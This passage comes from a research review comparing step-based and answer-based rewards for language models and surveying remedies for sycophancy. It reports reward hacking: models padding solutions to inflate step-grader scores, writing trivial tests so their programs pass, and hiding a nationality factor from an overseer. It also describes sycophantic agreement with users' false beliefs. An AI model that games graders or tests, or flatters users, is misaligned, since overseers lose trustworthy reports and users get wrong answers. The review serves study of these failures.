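| Its own right answers | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

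Outcome supervision produced almost as many right answers as process supervision, and it needed only the answer to each training problem, not a full solution. But more of its right answers came with faulty reasoning. One model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote in its solution that there are two days in a day.

The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 19.8 per cent in the first row would be 7.9 per cent if both raters had to see a mistake and 31.7 per cent if one was enough. The comparison also mixes two differences, because the process-supervised model learned by copying good steps written by people and was never scored on its own steps.

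The answer-trained grader had learned to predict whether final answers were correct, but its scores unexpectedly agreed more often with people's step labels (85 per cent of the time) than with the correctness of the final answer (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained a model on this grader's scores instead of directly on right answers, the rate of faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

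*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and far more human labels. Labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. To make the labels more useful, the researchers mostly showed labelers wrong solutions that the current step grader had rated highly.

The finished step grader chose one of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2 per cent of its choices were right, clearly more than for a grader trained on final answers. On recent examination questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step grader's choices were right 72.9 per cent of the time and the answer-trained grader's 63.8 per cent. The most common answer was right 61.3 per cent of the time.

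The two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which both learned from the same ones. A large step grader supplied the labels instead of people, and step labels again produced the better grader. An answer-trained grader also improved when the large grader, which could reject solutions like B, replaced the final-answer check in deciding which solutions counted as correct.

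This remains some of the clearest evidence that step labels produce better graders. Lightman and colleagues did not test whether a model reasons better when it is itself rewarded for its steps. They never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the grader's scores, so it had no opportunity to adapt to the grader's weaknesses.

### Steps against answers under verifiable rewards

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) rewarded the solving model directly. They trained copies of a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on primary school problems. They rewarded one copy for the right answer and another for the share of its steps that matched the intermediate results in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. Other copies received a mixture of the two rewards.

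| Reward | Right answers (1,319 problems) | Valid reasoning (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding steps produced the most correct answers. The paper's abstract says it also produced more valid reasoning, but the results show the opposite. The step-rewarded model reasoned validly on about 10 of the 45 problems, compared with 18 for the answer-only model, though a difference that small could be due to chance. The step-rewarded model also wrote the longest solutions, and a language model that classified the errors often found contradictions in them, which can happen even when most of the calculations are correct.

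The comparison was also unequal because the step reward used the intermediate results of every problem, while the answer reward used only the last number. Some of the 10-point advantage may come from this extra information. The advantage is a good reason for developers who have worked solutions to use them, but it doesn't show that rewarding steps is better in itself.

Other researchers have checked both the steps and the answer. *PRIME* (2026) reports that rewarding consistent reasoning as well as the right answer raised a model's average accuracy from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent, and a larger model's from 43.2 to 47.1. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that adding step checks improved accuracy by 4 to 5 per cent on problems that needed more operations than those in training. The strictest version of the reward also helped substantially.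 It gave credit for a right answer only if the steps were valid too, so solutions B and C would both receive none.

### How much faulty reasoning outcome rewards reinforce

Outcome rewards usually favour valid reasoning, because valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe the average reward roughly as follows:

average reward = v + g × (1 − v)

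Suppose v, the share of solutions with valid reasoning, is 0.4, and g, the chance that faulty reasoning still reaches the right answer, is 0.1. Out of 100 solutions, all 40 valid ones earn the reward, and so do 6 of the 60 faulty ones. Valid solutions therefore make up 87 per cent of the solutions that training reinforces, compared with 40 per cent of those the model wrote.

If a problem is so hard that only 5 of the 100 solutions are valid, about 9 or 10 faulty ones also earn the reward, so most of the reinforced solutions, roughly two thirds, are faulty. With pure guessing among four answer options, g rises to 0.25 and the faulty share to about 83 per cent. Outcome rewards are therefore safest when the model already solves a fair share of the problems and can't easily guess the answers.

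Researchers have found both a benefit and a problem with rewarding only answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a solution as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Models rewarded only for their answers still improved by this stricter measure, starting early in training, and the improvement extended to new problems.

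Ye and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in solutions with correct answers. It found flaws in 26 per cent of the solutions written by a model before reinforcement learning, but in 8 per cent of those written after training with outcome rewards. The two figures come from different sets of problems, so the improvement may be smaller or larger than it looks.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, found more errors in a newer model. Of 388 solutions with the right answer, half contained at least one wrong step, and 18 per cent of all their steps were wrong. In solutions with the wrong answer, about 50 per cent of the steps were correct. Rewarding only the final answer would reinforce the wrong steps in the first group and discourage the correct steps in the second.

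Outcome rewards can even teach a model to check steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a grader to write out its thoughts, label every step of a solution and then give an overall verdict, but they rewarded only the verdict. The grader still became much better at finding the first faulty step, and its score on a standard test rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

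Checking the steps could help the grader, since a solution with an invalid step usually has a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues expected a weaker effect where steps and results are less closely connected, or where a model can guess the verdict without examining the steps. Their results outside mathematics fit the first expectation. When the same model judged the actions of AI agents that searched for information or used tools, its accuracy in finding the first mistake rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent. All these results come from a model that grades others' work, and a model that writes its own solutions may not learn to check its steps.

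### Steps that only look right

A step grader learns from examples of good and bad steps. If the correct steps in those examples share features unrelated to validity, such as length or a confident mathematical style, the grader may reward those features, and a model trained on its scores can learn to produce them.

Ye and colleagues tested this by adding a step grader's average score to the outcome reward. The model wrote longer and longer solutions with repetitive steps, which raised the average much as the pointless sentences did in the pen example. They then used the grader only to remove correct solutions with poor steps from the training material, without counting its scores as a reward. The table shows the average percentage of right answers on five tests.

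| Model | Outcome reward | Step scores added | Step scores as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 |

The same grader lowered accuracy when its scores were part of the reward and raised it when they were used only to select examples. But the last column gives the better of two versions of the filter, and the other version did slightly worse than the plain outcome reward on Llama. Filtering also reduced flawed reasoning in correct solutions only from 8 to 6 per cent.

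*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models trained on a step grader's scores came to earn near-perfect ones while their accuracy stagnated. About 43 per cent of the gain in reward came from style. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public graders by editing solutions without changing their correctness. Two graders were most sensitive to added steps, and two to the position of steps. The grader that was most accurate on ordinary solutions could be less reliable on edited ones, so a developer can't choose a grader by its accuracy on ordinary solutions alone.

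*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) likewise rates step graders as easier to exploit than rewards based on the correct answer, because their scores are noisier and can favour long but empty reasoning.

One response is to use the step grader only when the model can't learn anything from the outcome reward. A common training method compares several solutions to the same problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If every solution is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has about a 66 per cent chance of failing all eight attempts in a group of eight. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a small model failed every attempt on 46 per cent of the problems in one collection and on 83 per cent in a harder one.

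Their method keeps the outcome reward when a group contains both right and wrong solutions. When all the solutions are wrong, it uses the step grader and credits each step with its own score plus the scores of the steps that follow. It then compares these totals within the group, so a phrase that raised every step's total equally would bring no advantage, though one that appeared in only some of the solutions still could.

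Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy rose by about 20 per cent for a smaller model and 12 per cent for a larger one. Training on step scores alone raised those scores but not correctness. However, their measurements show that step graders are less reliable on harder problems, and their method uses the grader only on problems the model can't yet solve. This restriction limits the harm a poor grader can do, but it doesn't improve the grader's judgments.

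Xie and colleagues replaced the general step grader with a separate checklist, or rubric, for each problem. A strong model wrote each rubric by comparing right and wrong solutions and listing what distinguished them, including good steps, typical errors and unusually useful ideas. During training, another language model decided which items a solution satisfied and at which step.

Earlier methods added up the checklist items and rewarded the whole solution. That encouraged visible effort, because a model could get more reward by correcting and rechecking itself. A model trained this way kept rewriting and rechecking its steps in 48 per cent of its attempts at a set of competition problems, often without finishing. Xie and colleagues instead gave each step its own reward, compared that reward with those for the same step in other solutions, and kept the outcome reward separate. This reduced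 the looping to 26.5 per cent of attempts and raised the share with both a right answer and entirely correct steps from 34.5 to 46.7 per cent. Average accuracy on six tests rose by 3.6 percentage points for one model and 2.8 for a larger one. The looping remained common, so the checklist still rewarded some unproductive effort.

### Approving an action without rewarding its results

Models increasingly act in several stages, and an early action can affect how an evaluator judges a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove the incentive to exploit this. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be.

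In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward for writing correct tests and another if its program passed them. With ordinary training, the second reward also reinforced how the model had written the tests, so it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on the researchers' own tests. The model trained with MONA received less reward but wrote better programs.

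In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from its summary. The researchers built the data so that using nationality earned more reward. The decisions still depended on nationality after ordinary training, but not after training with MONA. Penalising a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

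MONA stopped working in the loan task when the overseer's approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model continue from each summary and based approval on the decision the copy reached. The trained model again learned to use nationality. The overseer therefore has to base approval on whether a plan looks sensible in advance.

Among the methods tested on models, MONA is the closest parallel to process accountability. It removes the reward for setting up a later success through steps the overseer would not have approved, much as process accountability is meant to remove a manager's motive to rescue a failing project.

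MONA also has a similar drawback. An overseer won't approve a good plan that looks bad, and Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, which expert players first took for a blunder. They expected the trade-off to matter mainly for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, and did not recommend MONA for the models of that time. Their experiments were deliberately simple. The two with language models had only two stages, and in the programming task they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

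MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy. A flattering reply earns approval at once, so training that ignores later results still rewards it. A model can also earn approval by making a poor action look promising.

### Where the comparison with people fails

The meta-analysis found weak evidence that, for people, process accountability helps on simple tasks and outcome accountability on complex ones. For models, the case for rewarding steps is stronger when the task is long. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the information the final result contains about a step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that follow it. If each later step preserves 85 per cent of the information, about 20 per cent is left after ten steps and 0.03 per cent after fifty. Trying the same problem many times helps only a little, because a model's attempts tend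 to resemble each other.

Long solutions also make average step scores misleading. Emadi points out that someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will average 99 correct steps out of 100, but will complete all 100 without an error only 37 per cent of the time.

Limited attention can explain the contrast with the human results. Sharon and colleagues thought that people on complex tasks had too little attention left to examine their own methods. A model in training doesn't have to divide its attention between solving the problem and preparing for a review, because the grader looks at the steps afterwards. The tasks were also complex in different ways. Emadi's result depends on the number of steps, whereas the forecasters' task was hard because nobody knew which method would work.

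Research on people and on models largely agrees that evaluators need to understand a task to judge how it is done. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback otherwise, but they add that process feedback requires evaluators to understand the task. An engineer can measure how much power a computer chip uses without knowing how best to lay it out, but can't judge the steps of the design without that knowledge. Likewise, judging forecasters on their methods is of limited use if the evaluator doesn't know which methods predict well.

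Rewarding forecasters for persuasive explanations is a closer match to rewarding models for their steps. Forecasters judged partly on their explanations changed more readers' minds without making better forecasts, and models trained on step scores raised those scores without solving more problems. In both cases, the reward depended on a judgment of the reasoning, and it was easier to improve that judgment than to be right more often. However, the forecasters' readers benefited from the explanations, while padded mathematical steps help nobody.

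The resemblance ends when a program checks the model's work. A program that multiplies four by six has no opinion for the model to cater to. It returns the same result whether the user believes the answer is 24 or 26, so the distinction between known and unknown audiences doesn't apply. A model can still exploit a badly written check, but it gains nothing by trying to guess an evaluator's views.

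*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned grader, which predicts whether a step is good, from a program, which checks the step against fixed rules. The learned grader is more like an audience because its scores consistently favor certain kinds of steps, and a model can learn these patterns through repeated reward, just as it learns the preferences of human raters.

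People often explain a decision after making it, whereas a model writes its steps before its answer and can use them to reach it. Rewarding better steps may therefore directly improve the answer. But a step grader judges only the written steps, and Uesato and colleagues warn that these need not match the calculations inside the model that produce the answer.

Nearly all these experiments used mathematics or programming problems, and the prompts didn't include a user's opinion, so they don't measure whether rewarding steps makes a model less sycophantic. A model can get better at mathematics and still praise a user's weak business plan. OLMo 3, for example, sided with users more often after training with verifiable rewards.

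## Ways to stop evaluation from rewarding agreement

A program can check a sum, but not whether a business plan is good or who was wrong in a quarrel. For such questions, developers still depend on evaluators who may prefer agreement. Most proposed remedies either hide the user's opinion or change the scoring.

### Hiding the user's opinion

Hiding an opinion from a model keeps it from adjusting its answer to match. Similarly, subjects in the 1989 study hardly shifted their attitudes when they didn't know their partner's views. But chatbot users often include their opinion in the same message as the question, so someone has to remove it or get the model to disregard it.

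Telling a model to disregard information that could bias it works badly. Christian and Mazor tested such instructions on GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. Their most detailed figures come from yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the model gave when the text left out race and gender. Instructions to ignore race and gender reduced average favouritism somewhat but moved individual answers further from the blind ones. For GPT-4.1, the average difference in log-odds rose from 3.85 to 4.64, and to 9.24 when they asked the model what it would have decided if it hadn't known. Research on hindsight shows that people also can't reconstruct what they would have thought without a piece of knowledge, even when they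 have an incentive to.

Actually hiding the information worked much better. Christian and Mazor let the models send an edited question to a fresh copy of themselves and read the copy's answer. Models that received a properly blinded answer became much less sycophantic. But when told to ignore race and gender, the models chose to use the tool in only 24 to 30 per cent of cases, and Qwen's edited questions often contained a pronoun that revealed the person's gender. Opinions may be even harder to remove. If a user asks why so-called experts lie about climate change, removing the opinion leaves little of the question.

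Another option is to have the model reason before it sees the opinion. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that reason about images. When the researchers restored the reasoning a model had written without pressure, the model corrected most of its sycophantic answers on a reasoning-heavy task. An early answer alone may not be enough, since many of Wang's simulated auditors abandoned theirs when a partner objected.

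*SWAY* (2026) leaves the opinion in the prompt but has the model consider the question under both the user's premise and its opposite. This resembles pre-emptive self-criticism in people. Telling the model not to let the premise influence its answer did not eliminate sycophancy, but having it consider both premises brought sycophancy close to zero on the study's own measure. In a further check with Claude Sonnet, the model still responded to factual evidence for or against a claim.

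These methods add work to every conversation. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained the habit into the model instead:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question that contains no opinion.
2. The researchers add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option.
3. They train the model to give its original answer to the new version.

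The model supplies its own training answers, so nobody has to write new ones. The table shows how often each model avoided a user's wrong suggestion and how many questions it answered correctly without a suggestion.

| Model | Avoided wrong suggestion, before | After | Correct without suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
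| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The open Gemma models improved by 10 to 13 points. Gemini had less room to improve and gained three. Training the models' internal activity to match, rather than their answers, worked about equally well. When the researchers instead used preference training, with the uninfluenced answer as the preferred one, Gemini avoided following wrong suggestions only 73 per cent of the time.

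Consistency training can't correct a model whose original answer is wrong. The user's suggestion was wrong in every training example, and the test didn't include correct suggestions, so a model that had learned to distrust all suggestions would have scored very well. Irpan and colleagues warn that models may learn to ignore too much.

Developers could also hide the user's opinion from the graders, who then couldn't favour an answer for matching it. This wouldn't help if the answer gave the opinion away ("You're right that...") or if the grader shared the user's mistake. No published experiment appears to have compared two otherwise identical models, one trained on ratings from graders who saw the opinion and the other on ratings from graders who didn't.

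### Using evaluators who disagree

If evaluators have different opinions, a model can't please them all by adopting one. This could recreate one of the conditions that made people more self-critical, an audience whose views are unknown. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions also include an evaluator who cares about accuracy, and a small calculation shows why uncertainty about the evaluator's views is not enough on its own.

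Suppose answers to a question lie on a line. Half the graders hold position −1 and half hold +1, and each penalises an answer by its squared distance from their own position. For an answer *a*, the average penalty is:

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The penalty is smallest at 0, where it equals 1, and it equals 2 at either grader's position. The formula doesn't include the truth, so the answer with the lowest penalty is 0 even if the truth is 1. A model trained this way would learn to take the middle position, much as people who expected to justify a purchase tended to choose the middle product.

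Now add a penalty for being wrong, *w* times the squared distance between the answer and the truth, *t*. The best answer becomes:

a = w × t ÷ (1 + w)

If the truth is 1 and correctness counts as much as the graders' opinions (*w* = 1), the best answer is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 when correctness counts three times as much and to 0.9 when it counts nine times as much, but the graders' opinions always keep it below 1.

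The result depends on how graders penalise distance. If they use plain distance instead of squared distance, every answer from −1 to +1 gets the same average penalty, and even a tiny reward for correctness makes the truth the best answer. The result also depends on the graders' positions. If the truth is 1 and half the graders are at 0.6 and half at 1.4, the best answer under squared distance is 1, because their errors cancel out. Choosing graders from two opposing camps doesn't guarantee that their errors will cancel.

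If the prompt reveals which camp the model is answering, the model can output −1 for one camp and +1 for the other instead of a compromise, which is ordinary sycophancy.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested variable evaluators on a small open model. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition, and the model had to say whether it was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. If the researchers drew these values evenly, agreeing with a mistake earned 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so the variation gave the model no reason to be accurate.

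The researchers ran each version of the training nine times:

| What the prompt revealed about the evaluator | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| A random level of suggestibility | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| The true level of suggestibility | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Without accurate labels of the evaluator's suggestibility, training left false agreement at about the same rate as in the original model (47.4 per cent). With accurate labels, the model could learn when accuracy was rewarded. When the researchers then told it that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level it had not seen in training, false agreement fell by more than half on average. Results varied widely between runs because the model never learned to use the labels in three of the nine.

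Unlike keeping the audience unknown, this remedy improved the model by telling it more about its evaluator. But it leaves the tendency to agree in place. False agreement rose again when the label described a more suggestible evaluator, so anyone who can edit the label can bring the behaviour back.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles with four slants, two progressive and two conservative. The opposing slants didn't cancel out. Before this training, the model answered even-handedly 82 per cent of the time, though it also refused more often than it did afterwards. After training, the figure was 49.8 per cent without labels and 64.8 per cent with them. The researchers treat the result as a rough indication because the model that judged the articles was closely related to the one that wrote the training material.

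A more radical proposal uses no outside evaluators. The Bayesian truth serum, a survey research method, asks people to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies it to a group of answers from the same model. The reward reduced sycophancy about as much as training on the correct answers did. But all the experiments used one dataset, and rewarding the predictions alone worked nearly as well, though the study doesn't establish why. The method would also preserve the model's mistaken beliefs.

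### Correcting the reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia accept that evaluators may be biased and propose to cancel the effect during training. They require that training not make a model endorse users' false beliefs more often than it did before. Many models would meet this requirement, including useless ones, so the researchers look for the one whose answer probabilities differ least from those of the ordinary RLHF model, as measured by KL divergence.

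They prove that only one model fits this description. Developers could obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses the user's false belief:

penalty = ln(A ÷ C) ÷ β

ln is the natural logarithm and β is the strength of the optimisation, as before. *A* is the average of e^(β × reward) over the original model's agreeing answers, and *C* is the same average over its corrections. If *C* is at least as large as *A*, training would not increase agreement even without a penalty, so the penalty is zero.

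In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the penalty cancels the one-point lead for agreement, so agreement stays at 30 per cent instead of rising to 54.

The formula also reverses the rise in agreement in the earlier case, where a few unusually charming endorsements raised agreement although corrections scored higher on average. Its penalty of about 0.57 points brings agreement back from 64 per cent to the original 50. But training still favours the charming endorsements over the others, and they grow from 10 per cent of the model's agreeing answers to about 69 per cent, as they would in ordinary training.

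The penalty only prevents an increase. In OLMo 3, for example, preference training added about three points to an already high rate of abandoning correct answers, so a perfect penalty at that stage would have removed only those three points.

A penalty on agreement also requires developers to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. If they applied the penalty to true beliefs too, they would punish correct agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that users often only imply their views and that an answer can endorse them softly, so any automatic detector will make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation at scale, and a single penalty for all prompts prevents an increase in agreement with false beliefs only on average.

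The researchers didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. That result supports the general idea, but it doesn't show whether their penalty preserves more of the benefits of ordinary training than a cruder one would.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect sycophancy without knowing whether the user is right. The model answers the prompt twice, once as written and once without the user's opinion. A grader then scores how much the substance of the answer changes, so the model isn't penalized for agreement that would have occurred anyway.

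This score was one of 89 that the researchers added up to form the reward. They took the criteria from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, then set the weights by having each model rank possible answers with the constitution as a guide. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the weights derived from the rankings of one model, Gemma 3, rewarded it. The researchers could read the weight and change it, whereas the problem would have been hard to notice in an ordinary reward model.

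Gaebler and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to rate a text from 1 to 5 after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models tested. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for arguments. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave a sycophantic answer a good score. The researchers trained the models to imitate the best answers from a fixed set, so the models had little opportunity to search for weaknesses in the grader. Reinforcement learning would give them that opportunity, as it did with step rewards.

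### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

A model can resist all pressure by ignoring everything it reads, including evidence. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues therefore reward resistance to pressure and use of evidence separately in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026). For each question, they wrote two sets of evidence supporting opposite conclusions. In one example, the first set supports a universal basic income and the second contains evidence against it. The user always favours it, and speaks as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate.

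The model first answers from each set of evidence with no user opinion in the prompt. These two answers then serve as the standard for five parts of the reward:

- Pressure resistance rewards an answer that doesn't contradict the one given without pressure.
- Context fidelity rewards an answer that supports the same conclusion as the one given from the same evidence.
- Position consistency rewards the model for taking a clear position against the user when the evidence does.
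- A penalty discourages hedging and general agreement with the user.
- Factual correctness counts only in mathematics and physics.

The researchers then tested five small open models on a kind of pressure that wasn't included in training, a user who suggests a wrong answer. Sycophantic answers fell by about 16 or 17 percentage points in every model, for example from 71.5 to 55 per cent in Llama 3.1. All five models still gave sycophantic answers more than half the time.

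The parts of the reward appear to have different effects. Without the pressure term, Llama 3.1's answers shifted about five times as much between mild and strong pressure. Without the penalty on hedging, the model's score for empty agreement rose from zero to 0.29.

The evidence that the models became better at using evidence is much weaker. When Mohsin and colleagues checked their measures on invented answers, the measure of faithfulness to the evidence gave 0.001 to answers that always followed the evidence and 0.75 to answers that always agreed with the user. They treat a high score as good in the main text, but in the appendix they interpret it as a sign that a model ignores the evidence. The trained Llama 3.1's results on factual and opinion questions are also identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

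Training against claims of authority didn't help with everything. The models became no better at challenging a user's framing of a problem or at resisting moral sycophancy. On opinion questions, Llama 3.1 was no more resistant to a user who had invested years in a position.

The method's definition of pressure is also stricter than good reasoning requires. Under that definition, a model should answer exactly as it would have without the Nobel laureate's opinion, even though the opinion of someone who is usually right deserves some weight.

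### When resistance becomes stubbornness

Each of these remedies can make a model less willing to change its mind for good reasons. A test that counts only abandoned correct answers can't detect this. Suppose a user questions every answer from two models. Model A abandons 30 per cent of its correct answers and fixes 60 per cent of its mistakes, while Model B abandons 5 per cent and fixes 10 per cent.

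| Correct at first, out of 100 | Model A, after the challenge | Model B, after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68 | 78 |
| 30 | 63 | 35.5 |

The stubborn model does better on easy questions and much worse on hard ones. An ordinary sycophancy test would favour it on both.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both errors in four small open models. They challenged each model's correct answers without giving a reason, and responded to its wrong answers with a reference note supporting the correct one. They then trained the models to withstand challenges, accept evidence, or do both. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 in percentage points. Ideally, yielding falls and corrections rise.

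| Test | Yielding, trained to resist | Corrections, trained to resist | Yielding, trained on both | Corrections, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only to resist made it yield less on all four tests, but on two of them it also corrected far fewer mistakes when shown evidence. Training it both to resist and to accept correction was clearly better, though it made the model yield more in mathematics. Across all four models, the combined training failed to improve both behaviours together in 7 of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues, like Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, found that the two behaviours share internal components, which helps explain why changing one alone is hard.

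Even before this training, the models corrected fewer mistakes on average when the user presented the note as a personal opinion. Qwen3's correction rate fell from 54 to 40 per cent, although the note's content was the same. A model may therefore learn to trust anything that looks like a reference and distrust anything that begins with "I think", instead of assessing the content.

Simple instructions have a similar drawback. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave models prompts that warned against sycophancy and mentioned only the user. The models followed users less but also followed reliable sources less, and the two declines were strongly correlated (0.87 in the commercial models).

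In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), the user tentatively suggested the correct answer in 1,000 cases where a model had answered wrongly. Models that had learned from examples to resist sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of these suggestions. Models trained with the study's own method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 65 to 80 per cent and still resisted false suggestions well.

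However, rejecting a true suggestion isn't always a mistake in reasoning. The users in that test gave no evidence and said they weren't sure. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, since an unsupported guess may happen to be true and good evidence may point the wrong way. This applies the argument for process accountability to a model. By that standard, the reference notes that Ma and colleagues used are a fairer test than a user's lucky guess.

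*Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the correct answers a model abandons and the mistakes it corrects after a challenge, and reports that the balance depends on how much the model may write before answering. With room to reason, a model can find its own mistakes even when the challenge contains no information. A test that allows only very short replies may therefore exaggerate the harm that such challenges do in ordinary use.
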